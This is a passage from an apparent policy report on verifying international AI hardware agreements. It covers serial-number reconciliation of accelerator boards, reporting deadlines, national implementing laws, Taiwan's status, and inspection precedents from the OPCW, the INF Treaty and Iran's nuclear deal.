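Goods in transit could produce an even larger discrepancy when inspectors compare two companies' reports. The plant ships about 960 boards a day inside its trays. If a journey takes five days, about 4,800 boards will be in transit at the end of any quarter, and the sender will have reported them before the recipient does. An inspector who compared only totals could easily overlook another 200 missing from the recipient's report. With serial numbers, the inspector can check the recipient's next report to see which of the 4,800 arrived.

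### Comparing one company's report with another's

A unit balance can catch theft and careless bookkeeping, but a dishonest manager can falsify the figures so that they balance. If Harbour Electronics received 90,000 boards, secretly sold 200 and declared that it had received only 89,800, its expected stock would match the 4,900 boards that inspectors count. To detect the false figure, they would need a record from someone else.

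Three other sets of records are especially useful: the chip maker's count of boards supplied, customs records of what crossed the border, and the buyer's count of trays received. This table covers the case where one party files a false report and everyone else is honest.

| False report | Records that would expose it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plant understates boards received | Chip maker's shipments | 90,000 sent, 89,800 declared |
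| Chip maker understates boards supplied | Plant's receipts | 89,800 declared, 90,000 received |
| Plant exaggerates deliveries to a buyer | Buyer's receipts | 36,000 trays declared, 35,900 received |
| Plant names the wrong country | Customs records | Trays "for Industralia" enter another country |
| Buyer understates trays received | Plant's shipments and customs records | 36,000 sent, 35,900 declared |
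| Plant exaggerates scrap | None of the three | 500 boards declared as scrap, 300 destroyed |

Scrap is the hardest to check because nobody outside the plant receives it. Inspectors would have to see the remains or a certificate from a recycler they trust. Customs records wouldn't cover the 7,200 trays that stayed in Ruritania, a sixth of the plant's output, so only the local buyer could confirm those.

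A plant and its buyer can also agree to report the same false number. This is easiest when they have the same parent company, or when a government tells both what to write. Comparing reports from different countries helps catch this, since officials in one country can't easily change a figure reported in another.

Much of the necessary paperwork already exists. For American chip exports, Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking a random sample of shipments in two steps. An auditor first compares the licence with the invoice, purchase order and export filing, looking for differences in the parties, quantities and destinations. The auditor then compares the licence with the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill or bill of lading (the document that travels with the cargo), and the recipient's warehouse records. They rate the method's effectiveness as low on its own, because people can forge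 documents and hide behind complicated company structures. The method would probably work better for assembly plants than for the resellers they consider, because fewer companies handle the goods.

Firms may refuse to give an international agency all their sales records. Scher and colleagues would let each government see complete records from its own chip and server companies, while international inspectors checked limited samples. The fewer boards are missing, the larger the samples need to be. If 200 of the 90,000 boards were missing and inspectors asked to trace 300 at random, they would have about a 49% chance of picking at least one missing board. With 1,000 boards, the chance would be about 89%. Sampling would help keep sales records confidential, but it would save little work on the records themselves, because a computer could compare all 90,000 serial numbers just as easily.

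### A precedent from chemical weapons

The OPCW has the most relevant experience of comparing two states' reports of the same trade. Each year, states tell it how much of each listed chemical they exported to and imported from other countries. If two states' figures for a chemical differ by more than the threshold for declaring it, the OPCW writes to them. In one sample letter, one state has declared exporting 20 tonnes of triethanolamine, an industrial chemical, and its trading partner has declared importing 100 tonnes.

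Each state sees only the mismatches that involve it. Every mismatch has a reference key, so officials can discuss it without revealing classified details. An AI agency could do the same with serial numbers by comparing the two lists itself and sending each government only the numbers that didn't match.

The OPCW's handbook suggests eight steps for a state that receives a letter:

1. Check that the letter gives the state's own figures correctly.
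2. Look for patterns, including similar mismatches in earlier years.
3. Check whether officials made a mistake when they added up companies' reports.
4. Compare the figures with customs and licensing records.
5. Ask the companies to check their data again.
6. Consult the other state.
7. If the mismatch remains, tell the OPCW and consider looking for companies that didn't know they had to report.
8. Report the result and correct the declaration if necessary.

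The OPCW also lists common mistakes, and most have close equivalents in AI hardware.

| Mistake with chemicals | Possible equivalent with AI hardware |
|---|---|
| Reporting kilograms as tonnes | Reporting dies as GPUs, or boards as trays |
| Naming the country that sent the invoice | Naming the United States because Nvidia sold the boards, although they came from Taiwan |
| Counting an import twice because both the trader and the user reported it | Counting boards twice because both the chip designer and the assembler reported them |
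| Reporting the amount on a licence | Reporting trays ordered, not trays delivered |
| Overlooking goods that pass through a free port | Overlooking trays that change planes in a third country |

Some mismatches in declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention arose because states had not agreed on what "import" and "export" meant. According to the WTO, the treaty's members adopted a common interpretation in 2008 to reduce these mismatches. The OPCW advises importers to name the country that dispatched the goods and exporters to name the final destination. An AI agreement would need a similar rule from the start.

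Even with this procedure, the declarations don't match for most of the larger transfers. According to OPCW (2025), the declarations for 2023 showed 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals above the reporting threshold. Of these, 567, or 70%, had discrepancies, which involved 89 states. If an AI agency had to investigate that many mismatches a year, a real diversion could go unnoticed among the clerical errors.

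The record is much better for Schedule 1, which includes nerve agents. Both the sender and the recipient notified and declared 28 of the 29 transfers in 2023. Officials can probably be more careful with 29 transfers than with 1,600, and separate notices for individual transfers are easier to reconcile than yearly totals. AI hardware would involve far more shipments than Schedule 1, but boards are easier to identify than bulk chemicals, so a procedure based on serial numbers might work better than the one for Schedules 2 and 3.

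### How often to report

Under the Annex I calendar, a state could wait until 15 May 2028 to report a tray that left the plant on 2 January 2027, a delay of about 16 months. The table compares this with the shorter delays under quarterly, monthly and per-shipment deadlines. The quarterly deadline is the IAEA's rule for exports, and the other two are assumptions.

| Interval | Deadline | Latest report of the tray | GPUs the plant ships in the meantime |
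|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 15 May of the next year | 15 May 2028 | 945,000 |
| Quarterly | 60 days after the quarter | 30 May 2027 | 280,000 |
| Monthly | 15 days after the month | 15 February 2027 | 83,000 |
| Per shipment | Two days after dispatch | 4 January 2027 | 4,000 |

With yearly reports, missing accelerators could have been in use for more than a year before anyone noticed a discrepancy.

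Collecting the data more often needn't burden a plant much. A plant has to track the boards it receives and the trays it ships anyway, and 90,000 serial numbers fit in a spreadsheet. The American government already requires some reports at similar intervals. Avellar and Grunewald note that certain foreign data centres with special permission to receive American chips must keep inventory logs and report twice a year, and that chip plants must report on some of their customers every quarter.

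Governments may find frequent deadlines harder than firms do. Only 76 of the 102 states that submitted yearly chemical declarations in 2024 met the deadline, according to the OPCW. The UK government collects data from about 350 organisations a year, and its *Annual Report for 2024 on the operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* records that Britain submitted its declaration for 2023 on 19 March 2024. The work should be lighter for AI hardware, since the earlier rough estimate was only 18 to 60 tray plants worldwide, but monthly reports would create twelve deadlines a year.

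Secrecy is the stronger argument against very frequent reports. A notice for every shipment would show almost immediately which companies were receiving accelerators and where a valuable cargo was. Monthly figures would show when a customer had sped up or delayed a project. Quarterly figures reported two months later are less revealing, though a firm might still want to keep them from investors until it publishes its results.

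Shorter periods also make goods in transit a bigger problem. The 4,800 boards on a five-day journey are about 6% of a quarter's shipments but 17% of a month's. The 60-day delay after each quarter also helps, because nearly all of those boards will have arrived before the agency compares the reports.

Quarterly reports therefore seem the best compromise for trade between members of an agreement. Plants would keep a record of each shipment and hand it over if the quarter's figures didn't match. Exports to countries outside the agreement need a stricter rule, since no government there has a duty to confirm that the trays arrived. The plant could report each of these shipments before it leaves. The chemical weapons treaty has a comparable safeguard for Schedule 3 chemicals going to non-members. The buyer and its government must both certify how the chemicals will be used and that the buyer won't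 resell them.

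## Who could require assemblers to report

An international agreement binds governments, not the companies that own factories. If Ruritania joined an agreement on assembly declarations, Harbour Electronics could refuse to file a declaration until Ruritanian law required it. In some countries a treaty becomes domestic law automatically, but officials would still need rules on deadlines, forms and penalties.

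### How Britain and the United States did it

The UK's *Nuclear Safeguards Act 2000* lets the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) demand any information Britain needs for its Additional Protocol declaration. It also lets ministers order firms to identify themselves. The ONR explains that the government knows about some of these firms but may be unaware of others.

The UK's *Nuclear Safeguards (Notification) Regulations 2004* require anyone who carries out an Annex I activity in Britain to tell ONR by 15 January of the following year. The short notice gives the firm's name and address, the activity and each place where it happens. ONR then writes to ask for details. This two-step process would suit AI hardware, since a small workshop could report that it solders accelerators onto boards before anyone asks it for serial numbers.

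In the United States, commercial sites report to the Commerce Department unless the nuclear regulator licenses them or they are on Energy or Defense Department property, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Summary of Additional Protocol Declaration and Complementary Access Provisions* (2008). The bureau (BIS) also runs export controls, so it would be an obvious choice to collect assembly declarations. The table's American deadlines come from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reporting requirements*, and the penalties come from its *Enforcement* (2008). The last column is an illustration.

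| | Britain | United States | Possible AI law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Anyone doing Annex I work in the country | Commercial sites doing Annex I work | Operator of each board or tray plant |
| First report | 15 January of the next year | 31 January of the next year | 30 days before production starts |
| Later reports | Within 14 days of a change in the firm's details | 31 January each year, even if nothing has changed | 30 days after each quarter |
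| Answers to follow-up questions | By the date in ONR's letter | Within 15 days | Within 15 days |
| Penalty for not reporting | A fine | If wilful, up to $25,000 per violation, five years in prison, or both | A fine based on the value of the unreported hardware, or prison |

The nuclear deadlines work because governments have until 15 May to send their declarations to the IAEA. With quarterly AI declarations due after 60 days, a firm that reported within 30 days would leave its government 30 days to check the figures. Firms should also register plants before work starts there, because the British timetable would let a plant run for about a year before the firm had to identify it.

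A $25,000 penalty would not deter an assembler, because the GPUs on Harbour Electronics' 200 missing boards would be worth $16 million at the earlier estimate of $40,000 per accelerator. Prison is a more serious threat. In Britain, someone who knowingly or recklessly gives false information can be imprisoned for up to two years, and directors are personally liable for an offence they agreed to or allowed through neglect.

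Under the British Act, a firm also can't refuse to answer ONR on the grounds that it promised a customer secrecy. A similar law would stop an assembler from using its contract with Nvidia as an excuse. To protect firms, the Act allows prison for officials who leak information about a particular business.

Laws like these can take years. Britain signed its first Additional Protocol in September 1998 and passed the Act in May 2000, but ONR records that the protocol came into force only in April 2004. The United States enacted its implementing law in December 2006, and its protocol took effect in January 2009. Legislation wasn't the only cause of delay, but an AI agreement that took as long would take effect several hardware generations late. Governments could save time by passing the domestic law first.

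### Taiwan

Taiwanese firms do much of the world's accelerator assembly, but Taiwan can't sign most treaties. It left the United Nations and the IAEA in 1971, when the People's Republic of China took over China's seat. President Obama told Congress in the White House's *Text of a Proposed Agreement for Cooperation* (2014) that Taiwan's political status prevents it from formally joining multilateral non-proliferation agreements. Even so, IAEA inspectors work in Taiwan.

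They do so because of a 1955 supply deal. The United States agreed to help Taiwan with civilian nuclear energy, and American officials inspected the results. The Nuclear Safety Commission's *IAEA*, a page by Taiwan's nuclear regulator, explains that a three-way agreement later gave this job to the IAEA. The commission dates the agreement to 1964, but the three parties signed the current version on 6 December 1971, six weeks after the UN vote on China's seat (IAEA, *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement*, 1972).

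By its terms, the three-way agreement covers only nuclear goods that the United States supplied, and material that Taiwan used in them or produced with them. It extends to everything else through a legal fiction in which Taiwan's authorities treat all nuclear material, facilities and equipment on the island as if they had come from the United States. According to an assessment that the White House sent to Congress with the 2014 text, this brings Taiwan's whole nuclear programme under safeguards. Suppliers in other countries, including Canada, France and Australia, have used the same legal fiction.

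The arrangement also survived the end of diplomatic relations. When the United States recognised Beijing in 1979, Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act, which kept existing agreements in force. New agreements are made through two bodies that are formally not governments, the American Institute in Taiwan (AIT) and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office (TECRO). In December 2013 they signed a new nuclear agreement, which entered into force on 22 June 2014, according to the Nuclear Safety Commission.

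Additional Protocol measures apply in Taiwan through an exchange of letters. In March 1998 the IAEA's head of safeguards proposed them to the chairman of Taiwan's Atomic Energy Council, who accepted in June. Taiwan's nuclear power programme was the first to come under the measures. The 2013 agreement reinforces the letters by applying the measures to nuclear material and equipment transferred to Taiwan.

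The 2013 agreement is stricter than Annex I on manufacturing, because it bars Taiwan from making nuclear equipment or components without the written consent of both sides. If the IAEA stopped applying safeguards, the agreement would also let American officials examine designs, demand records and send inspectors whom TECRO had accepted.

The IAEA uses a footnote to handle the diplomatic problem of Taiwan's status. *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) counts 191 states with safeguards agreements in force and adds "And Taiwan, China" in a note.

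A similar arrangement is possible for AI servers. AIT and TECRO would sign an agreement on accelerators and boards, a Taiwanese ministry would exchange letters with the AI agency, and Taiwan's legislature would pass a law requiring plants to report. An "as if American" clause could cover every accelerator board that a Taiwanese plant makes, whoever designed the chips.

The United States would have less leverage over Taiwan than it had with nuclear energy, though. Taiwan relied on American reactors and fuel, and the 2013 agreement lets Washington respond to a serious violation by demanding the return of what it supplied. American companies depend on Taiwan's factories for AI hardware, so cutting off cooperation would hurt both sides.

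China could also object. Beijing called Taiwan's ratification of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty illegal, although IAEA inspections continued. If China joined an AI agreement, it might insist that Taiwan report through Beijing, which Taiwan would almost certainly refuse. An arrangement like the nuclear one isn't guaranteed in other fields. Taiwan can't join the Chemical Weapons Convention, so its chemical plants don't appear in members' declarations to the OPCW.

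A new agreement could avoid part of the dispute by admitting customs territories as well as states. The World Trade Organization does this, and Taiwan has been a member since 2002.

### A Taiwanese firm, an American design and a Mexican plant

If a Foxconn subsidiary in Mexico assembles 10,000 Rubin trays in a quarter for a data centre in Brazil, three governments have some grounds to demand the figures.

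| Government | What it can do | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico, where the plant is | Enter the plant, take records and fine the operator | Plants in countries outside the agreement |
| Taiwan, where the parent company is | Order Foxconn's headquarters to hand over its subsidiary's figures | Plants that belong to firms from elsewhere |
| United States, where the designer is | Order Nvidia to report its suppliers and the boards it bought or sold | Other countries' designs, and boards that Nvidia never handled |

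Mexico should have the main duty because it is the only one of the three that can send officials into the building without another government's permission. A rule based on location also applies regardless of who owns the plant or designed the tray. The Additional Protocol likewise assigns manufacturing reports by location.

Reports from accelerator designers to the United States government would be a useful check on the reports from assembly plants. Most of the leading designers are American, so one government could collect figures on plants in many countries. But designer reports would be a poor substitute for plant reports, because most of the figures would disappear if the United States stayed out of the agreement, and Huawei's would disappear if China did.

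Taiwan's claim matters most when the plant is in a country that hasn't joined. A Taiwanese law could require Foxconn to report on its subsidiaries in such countries, but not on those in Mexico if Mexico were already reporting. A subsidiary might argue that local law forbids it to share the data, and Taiwanese inspectors couldn't visit to check.

To avoid double counting, each report should use the plant's code and state whether it is the main report or a check on someone else's.

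### Have the host countries done this before?

Mexico, Vietnam and Thailand have Additional Protocols in force, so their officials have some practice collecting information from firms and sending it to an international agency. Mexico's protocol dates from 2011 and Vietnam's from 2012. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *Thailand* dates Thailand's to 2017.

Malaysia is the exception, which matters because Wiwynn has a site in Johor Bahru. The country signed an Additional Protocol in 2005 but hadn't brought it into force by mid-2025, and the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor urges it to do so. Malaysia does have some other relevant experience, having required firms since July 2025 to obtain a permit and give notice before exporting American AI chips.

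This experience is only modest evidence that the four could manage assembly declarations. None is a major maker of nuclear equipment, so their Annex I entries may be short or empty. Their nuclear regulators also have little reason to know the electronics factories in Guadalajara or Johor. A trade or economy ministry would probably need to handle the declarations, with advice from colleagues who have dealt with the IAEA.

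Voluntary agreements also spread slowly. In *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, Kerr and Nikitin (2017) counted 129 Additional Protocols in force, 20 years after the IAEA approved the model text. By mid-2025 there were 144, and 47 states with safeguards agreements still had none. An AI agreement could work without most of those states, but it would need nearly all of the few states that host large assembly plants.

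### What if the United States and China exempt themselves?

The five recognised nuclear-weapon states accepted weaker obligations than other states. Britain's 1998 protocol covered Annex I work only where it was linked to a country without nuclear weapons. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Protocol Additional to the Agreement between the United Kingdom* (2018), which replaced it after Brexit, keeps this limit. A British factory that makes control rods for British reactors therefore needn't appear in the declaration, but one that makes them for a reactor in Spain must.

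China and Russia limited inspections too. Hiroshima for Peace, a disarmament website, reports that their protocols do not provide for complementary access, the IAEA's right to visit places beyond those under routine inspection. The United States accepted more by adopting the model text, though it kept the right to exclude activities of direct national security significance. It was the first nuclear-weapon state to host a complementary access visit.

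These exceptions make some sense in nuclear safeguards, which exist to stop other countries from building weapons. The IAEA doesn't need to find out whether Britain has nuclear weapons. An AI agreement would have a different purpose, because it would most need to check AI development in the United States and China.

If both countries copied the British wording, a plant in Texas that supplied a Texas data centre would have nothing to declare, and neither would a Chinese plant that built Huawei servers for a Chinese customer. China's share of world server revenue is about 16%. Assuming that American plants assemble another 20%, and that nearly all of these servers are used in the country where they are assembled, the declarations would miss more than a third of world output. Firms that disliked reporting would also have a reason to move assembly to the United States.

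A mutual exemption would favour China. Taiwan and Mexico supplied about 70% of American server imports in the first half of 2026, so their declarations would still show much of what American data centres received. But no declaration would cover servers that Chinese plants made for Chinese customers. American negotiators would therefore have a good reason to reject the exemption, even if they disliked reporting on their own plants.

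A narrower exception could protect military customers. Every plant would report all its boards and trays, but a government could replace a military buyer's name with a code. Inspectors would know how many accelerators had gone to such buyers, but not who the buyers were. Governments might abuse this exception, so the agreement should cap the number of accelerators it can cover.

Britain's 2004 regulations require firms to report all Annex I work in the country, although the protocol obliges Britain to declare only part of it. As another compromise, the US and Chinese governments could likewise collect complete figures from their assemblers now and negotiate later over how much to share.

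### Reporting without a treaty

The United States could require reports from many foreign assemblers without waiting for a treaty. Its export controls already apply to some foreign-made goods that depend on American technology, software or equipment. A server from a Malaysian plant may need an American licence, depending on its accelerators and destination. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could make regular production reports a condition of that licence. This method works poorly for servers that stay in Malaysia or go to a country for which no licence is needed.

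Such powers can reach companies abroad, as a January 2025 rule shows. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* explains that BIS wrote the rule after Huawei obtained TSMC chips through intermediaries. It covers chip plants and packaging firms that export processors made with 16-nanometre or finer technology, which includes modern accelerators. To avoid needing a licence, the exporter must have a trusted designer or packaging firm confirm that the chip falls below certain limits. Chip plants must also vet the companies that design their chips and report to BIS. A Taiwanese company therefore has to collect information about its customers for the American government, although Taiwan has signed no treaty on the subject.

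The rule doesn't cover servers. The companies it calls "assembly and test" package chips but don't put them on boards. BIS could extend the rule by letting packaging firms ship accelerators only to board plants that had agreed to report. A plant that stopped reporting would lose its supply of accelerators, which would be a quicker and probably more effective punishment than a fine.

It is less clear how long the reporting duty lasts. CSIS says the chip plants' periodic reports end on 13 April 2026, when designers were due to move to a stricter approval process. Avellar and Grunewald, writing in 2026, still list quarterly reports among the plants' obligations. The Commerce Department can create or cancel such a duty on its own, which makes it a weak basis for a long-term agreement. In May 2025, the department announced that it was withdrawing a companion rule on worldwide chip exports, four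 months after issuing it.

CSIS also doubts that BIS can track so many transactions, and points out that these controls depend on America's technological lead. They would have little effect on a Chinese plant that used Chinese accelerators. The reports go to the US government, so other governments would have to trust its account of them.

Chip designers could require reports through their supply contracts. Nvidia might tell assemblers to record the serial number of every board and share the records with an independent auditor. If assemblers refused, it could send future accelerators elsewhere. This could start within months, at least for Nvidia's products. But Nvidia profits from selling more accelerators and may not want to publicise where they go, so a government would probably have to order it to include these terms.

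A coalition of friendly governments could agree on a common reporting form. The most relevant coalition is Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025 with partners including Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. More countries joined in 2026. The *Pax Silica Declaration* promises cooperation on supply chains for computing hardware, advanced manufacturing and logistics, and on enforcing members' rules to protect sensitive technology. It contains no duty to report, but members could add one and test the form on their own plants. China would probably see the results as a tool for restricting its access to chips.

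### Who would want to report?

An ODM has reason to object, because reporting costs money and the figures could reveal its customers' plans. It would object more strongly if a rival in another country didn't have to report, since customers who valued secrecy might switch to that rival. A rule that covered every large assembler would remove that disadvantage. Reporting could help honest firms if it earned them faster export licences or helped them show that missing servers had disappeared after leaving their plants.

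Host countries compete for these factories, so Mexico may hesitate to require reporting if Vietnam doesn't. But Mexico also depends on access to the American market, and the United States could offer it low tariffs or easier licensing in return for declarations. Malaysia has a similar incentive, since it wants to keep its supply of American accelerators. Taking part would give Taiwan a recognised role in an international system, which its government has long wanted. But detailed reports could show China which Taiwanese plants matter most, so Taiwan would want the agency to withhold addresses and exact output from other members.

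China would give up the most secrecy. Its declarations could show how many accelerators Huawei can produce and how much it still relies on foreign parts, and American officials could use that information to tighten export controls. In return, China would learn more about production for American companies, much of which outsiders can already estimate from company results and trade data. That exchange alone seems a bad deal for China. It would have more reason to accept if the same agreement limited American AI development or relaxed the controls on what Chinese companies can buy.

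## Inspecting assembly plants

A government that agrees to report its assemblers' output might still refuse to let foreign inspectors into the plants. The Additional Protocol gives inspectors fairly weak rights at factories that make nuclear equipment. Two other agreements went further. A 1987 missile treaty put inspectors at factory gates, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran put cameras and seals in centrifuge workshops.

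### What the Additional Protocol allows

Article 4 of the IAEA model text bars the agency from "mechanistically or systematically" checking what states declare. At an ordinary factory that a state lists under Annex I, inspectors can use complementary access only to resolve a question about the declaration or an inconsistency in it. The agency normally asks the state for an explanation first, though it can skip this step if the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. It then gives at least 24 hours' written notice, stating its reasons and the planned activities. Inspectors come during regular working hours, and government officials can accompany them as long as the officials don't slow them down.

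The rule is stricter for a workshop on a nuclear site. Rotating Machines, the imaginary company in the IAEA's sample forms, makes its centrifuges in a building at a nuclear research site. The IAEA can visit any building there to check for undeclared nuclear work, even if it has found no inconsistency. If inspectors are already at the site for a routine inspection, two hours' notice can be enough. AI assembly plants are on ordinary industrial estates, so an agreement that copied the Protocol would give inspectors only the narrower right to visit when they have found an inconsistency.

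Inspectors at an Annex I factory can look around, take environmental samples, use radiation detectors and examine production and shipping records. The samples and radiation detectors would be useless at a server plant. The Protocol mentions counting items only for nuclear material and doesn't list seals among the tools for Annex I factories. An AI agreement would therefore have to add the right to count boards, scan their serial numbers and seal a storeroom.

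If a state can't give access to an Annex I factory, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency by other means. For a tray plant, the buyer might let inspectors examine the trays after delivery, which could settle a question about one shipment. Or the plant might offer a live video tour, but this is weaker evidence because the person holding the camera chooses what to film.

States also have some control over who visits. A state has three months to reject an inspector the agency proposes. If it does not, it must provide a visa valid for at least a year. Taiwan would probably reject Chinese citizens, and China might reject Americans. The agency would need enough inspectors with approval and visas for each country in advance, because a team still waiting for visas could not visit a plant on 24 hours' notice.

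The ban on systematic checking makes some sense for nuclear equipment, because the IAEA's main evidence comes from its detailed accounts of nuclear material. In an AI agreement, the count of boards and trays might be the main evidence. Inspectors would need to make some routine visits, including to plants whose figures look perfect, to find out whether plants keep honest records.

### A visit to a tray plant

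Suppose the agency asks about the 200 boards missing from Harbour Electronics' accounts, and Ruritania can't explain them. The agency sends a notice on Monday morning, and four inspectors arrive on Tuesday for two days. This example assumes that the agreement includes the extra rights to count, scan and seal.

The inspectors first copy the plant's stock list, shipping records and test log. They do this before anyone knows which boards they will examine, so that a clerk can't correct an entry after seeing an inspector pick up a board.

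Three of them then count the boards in the storeroom, on the production line, at the repair benches and in the scrap area. If the plant has about 4,900 boards that day and each takes ten seconds, the count takes nearly 14 hours of work, or about four and a half hours for three people. They seal each storeroom after counting it so that staff can't move boards from one room to the next and inflate the total.

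Next, the inspectors choose 150 boards at random and look up their serial numbers on the plant's list. Staff power on the same boards so that the inspectors can verify the accelerators' identities electronically. If 2% of the boards were dummies with copied labels, the sample would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. Powering on 150 liquid-cooled boards could occupy the test stations for hours, so the company might ask for a sample of 60, which would lower the chance to about 70%. The inspectors also pick serial numbers from the list and ask staff to produce the boards, because checking only boards found in the storeroom wouldn't reveal listed boards that don't exist.

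The test log may be the most useful record. The plant needs it anyway, and the test equipment can write it automatically. Harbour Electronics declared 43,200 trays for the quarter. If the log shows that 43,300 different trays passed testing and the extra 100 aren't in the building, the plant has probably shipped 100 trays without declaring them. At two boards per tray, that would account for all 200 missing boards. The inspectors must count trays rather than tests, because a tray that fails and then passes after a repair appears in the log twice.

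A dishonest manager could delete entries from the log or ship trays without testing them. The plant could make deletions easier to detect by sending the agency an encrypted copy of the log every day, which the agency would open only during an inspection.

The fourth inspector spends both days at the loading dock. The plant ships about 480 trays a day, so the inspector sees roughly 960, or 2% of the quarter's output. The inspector can test whether the shipping records are reliable by checking that they list every pallet that leaves, with the right number of trays and the right destination, although a thief would avoid those two days.

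A day's notice would give the plant time to remove undeclared boards, and a van could probably carry 200 of them. The test log and the chip maker's records would then be more useful than the count. Hiding a shortage would be harder, because the serial numbers of boards borrowed from another plant wouldn't match the list.

Under the Protocol, the IAEA has 60 days to tell the state what its inspectors did, and it must report the results within 30 days of establishing them. That would be slow for a plant that reports every quarter. The inspectors and the plant manager could sign a copy of the count before the team leaves, so neither side can change the figures later.

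### Protecting commercial secrets

The Protocol lets a state ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets, to meet safety or security requirements, or to avoid spreading information that could help someone build nuclear weapons. The agency and the state then agree on what inspectors will see, but the arrangement must still let the inspectors resolve the question that prompted the visit.

This table suggests how managed access could work at a tray plant.

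| Secret | How a visit could reveal it | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's design | Inspectors see an unreleased board | Staff cover the board except for its label and the tops of the accelerators |
| Customer's order volumes | Shipping records list every delivery | Codes replace customers' names, and only a few agency staff can read them |
| Yield, the share of products that pass their tests | Test log records every failure | Software shows inspectors only the identifiers of trays that passed |
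| Production methods | Inspectors walk past automated lines | Staff put up screens, choose the route and take any photographs |

Designs are probably the easiest to protect, because inspectors only need to know which accelerators a board has and how many. Volumes are harder, since someone at the agency must match each shipment with the buyer's report. Yields are harder still, because Harbour Electronics can hide how many trays failed their first test, but it has to report the 500 boards it scrapped, about 0.6% of those it received, or its accounts won't balance.

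A firm could abuse managed access by declaring a whole hall secret. To prevent this, the agreement could require the firm, for each area it closes, to offer inspectors another way to answer their question. For example, if a firm closes a customer's private production line, inspectors could wait at the door and count the boards going in and the trays coming out.

### Watching the gates at Votkinsk and Magna

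The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 applied the same idea to entire factories. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up a class of land-based missiles, and each wanted to know that the other had stopped making them. *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, part of an official American history, explains that each country could station up to 30 inspectors at one plant in the other country around the clock for up to 13 years. The inspectors could patrol the fence and check what left through the gates, but couldn't enter the plant.

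On 2 July 1988, a team of 24 Americans went to Votkinsk, a closed Soviet city about 1,000 kilometres from Moscow, and 21 Soviet inspectors arrived in Magna, Utah. The Magna plant had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile. According to *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*, it is the only American defence plant that Soviet inspectors monitored continuously. It is a useful precedent for a commercial server plant because it belonged to a private company, Hercules.

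The Americans had to tell two similar missiles apart. Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and was still assembling the SS-25, which it allowed. Both left the plant by rail in canisters of similar size and weight, and their first stages looked alike, but the second stage was 2.87 metres long on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres long on the SS-25. The treaty therefore let the Americans weigh and measure railcars and use an X-ray machine to see the missile inside. Eight times a year, they could also have a canister opened.

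An inspector at a server plant could have the same trouble telling a box of accelerator trays from a box of ordinary servers. Opening a random sample of boxes would help. If 5% of the boxes labelled as ordinary servers contained accelerators, opening 60 of them at random would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

The small size of accelerator boards is a bigger problem. Between 400 and 500 vehicles entered and left Magna each week, but Soviet inspectors needed to measure only cargo that could hold a large missile stage, initially one more than 3.68 metres long. A thief could carry accelerator boards out by hand, and could remove 200 in a quarter by taking about two a day. Guards would have to search bags and private cars as well as trucks. Employees would probably accept these searches more readily from their employer's own security staff than from foreign inspectors.

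Gate monitoring also takes time to set up. The American X-ray machine still wasn't working a year after the treaty took effect, and inspectors relied on simpler checks in the meantime. Scanners that read labels on boxes should be easier to install, though both governments would want to examine them for hidden cameras or other spying equipment.

The two countries accepted such intrusive monitoring partly because it was reciprocal. Each had inspectors at the other's gate, so a country that treated the other's inspectors badly risked the same treatment for its own. The United States and China could make a similar bargain over a server plant in Texas and one in China. Mexico would have less reason to agree, because it has no comparable interest in watching an American or Chinese plant.

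Monitoring ended at both plants on 31 May 2001, when the inspection rights expired, according to *Making the World Safer*, from the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency.

### Watching the machines in Iran

Under the 2015 Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, Iran limited its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. Part of the deal covered the production of centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows, the flexible joints that connect sections of a rotor. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) describes continuous monitoring of the equipment that made these parts, including with cameras and seals. The aim was to confirm that Iran used the equipment only for work the deal allowed.

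| | INF plants | Iran's workshops |
|---|---|---|
| What inspectors watched | Cargo leaving two plants | Machines making rotor tubes and bellows |
| Main tools | Resident inspectors, scales, measuring devices and an X-ray machine | Cameras, seals and visits |
| Access inside | None | Yes |
| Period | July 1988 to May 2001 | January 2016 to February 2021 |
| Why it ended | Inspection rights expired | Iran stopped cooperating |

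Inspectors at an AI plant could similarly monitor the soldering line or the test stations. A camera could count boards as they leave the oven, and a sealed counter could record how many trays pass their tests. This would need fewer people than checking a gate and be harder to evade by carrying boards out one at a time. But the firm would give up more secrecy because the cameras would be inside the building.

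The cost of verification in Iran was modest. The IAEA put it at €10.4 million a year for the whole nuclear deal and Iran's Additional Protocol together, including enrichment plants and other sites. Iran had approved 122 inspectors, although most of them wouldn't have been in the country at any one time.

### What happened after monitoring stopped

The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began abandoning its commitments a year later. In February 2021 Iran stopped carrying them out altogether and stopped applying its Additional Protocol. This threatened the agency's continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record that lets inspectors rely on an earlier count instead of starting again.

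The loss was gradual at first. The agency still had monitoring equipment in Iran but couldn't get to it. Crisis Group records that in September 2021 the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Board of Governors he was growing less confident that it could maintain continuity. In November, according to The Jerusalem Post, he complained that inspectors couldn't enter the centrifuge workshop at Karaj to restore surveillance. In 2022 Iran moved work from Karaj to new workshops at Isfahan and Natanz, so watching the original building would no longer have been enough.

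In June 2022 Iran removed all the monitoring equipment the IAEA had installed under the deal. The IAEA concluded that it had permanently lost continuity of knowledge about the production and stock of centrifuges, rotors and bellows.

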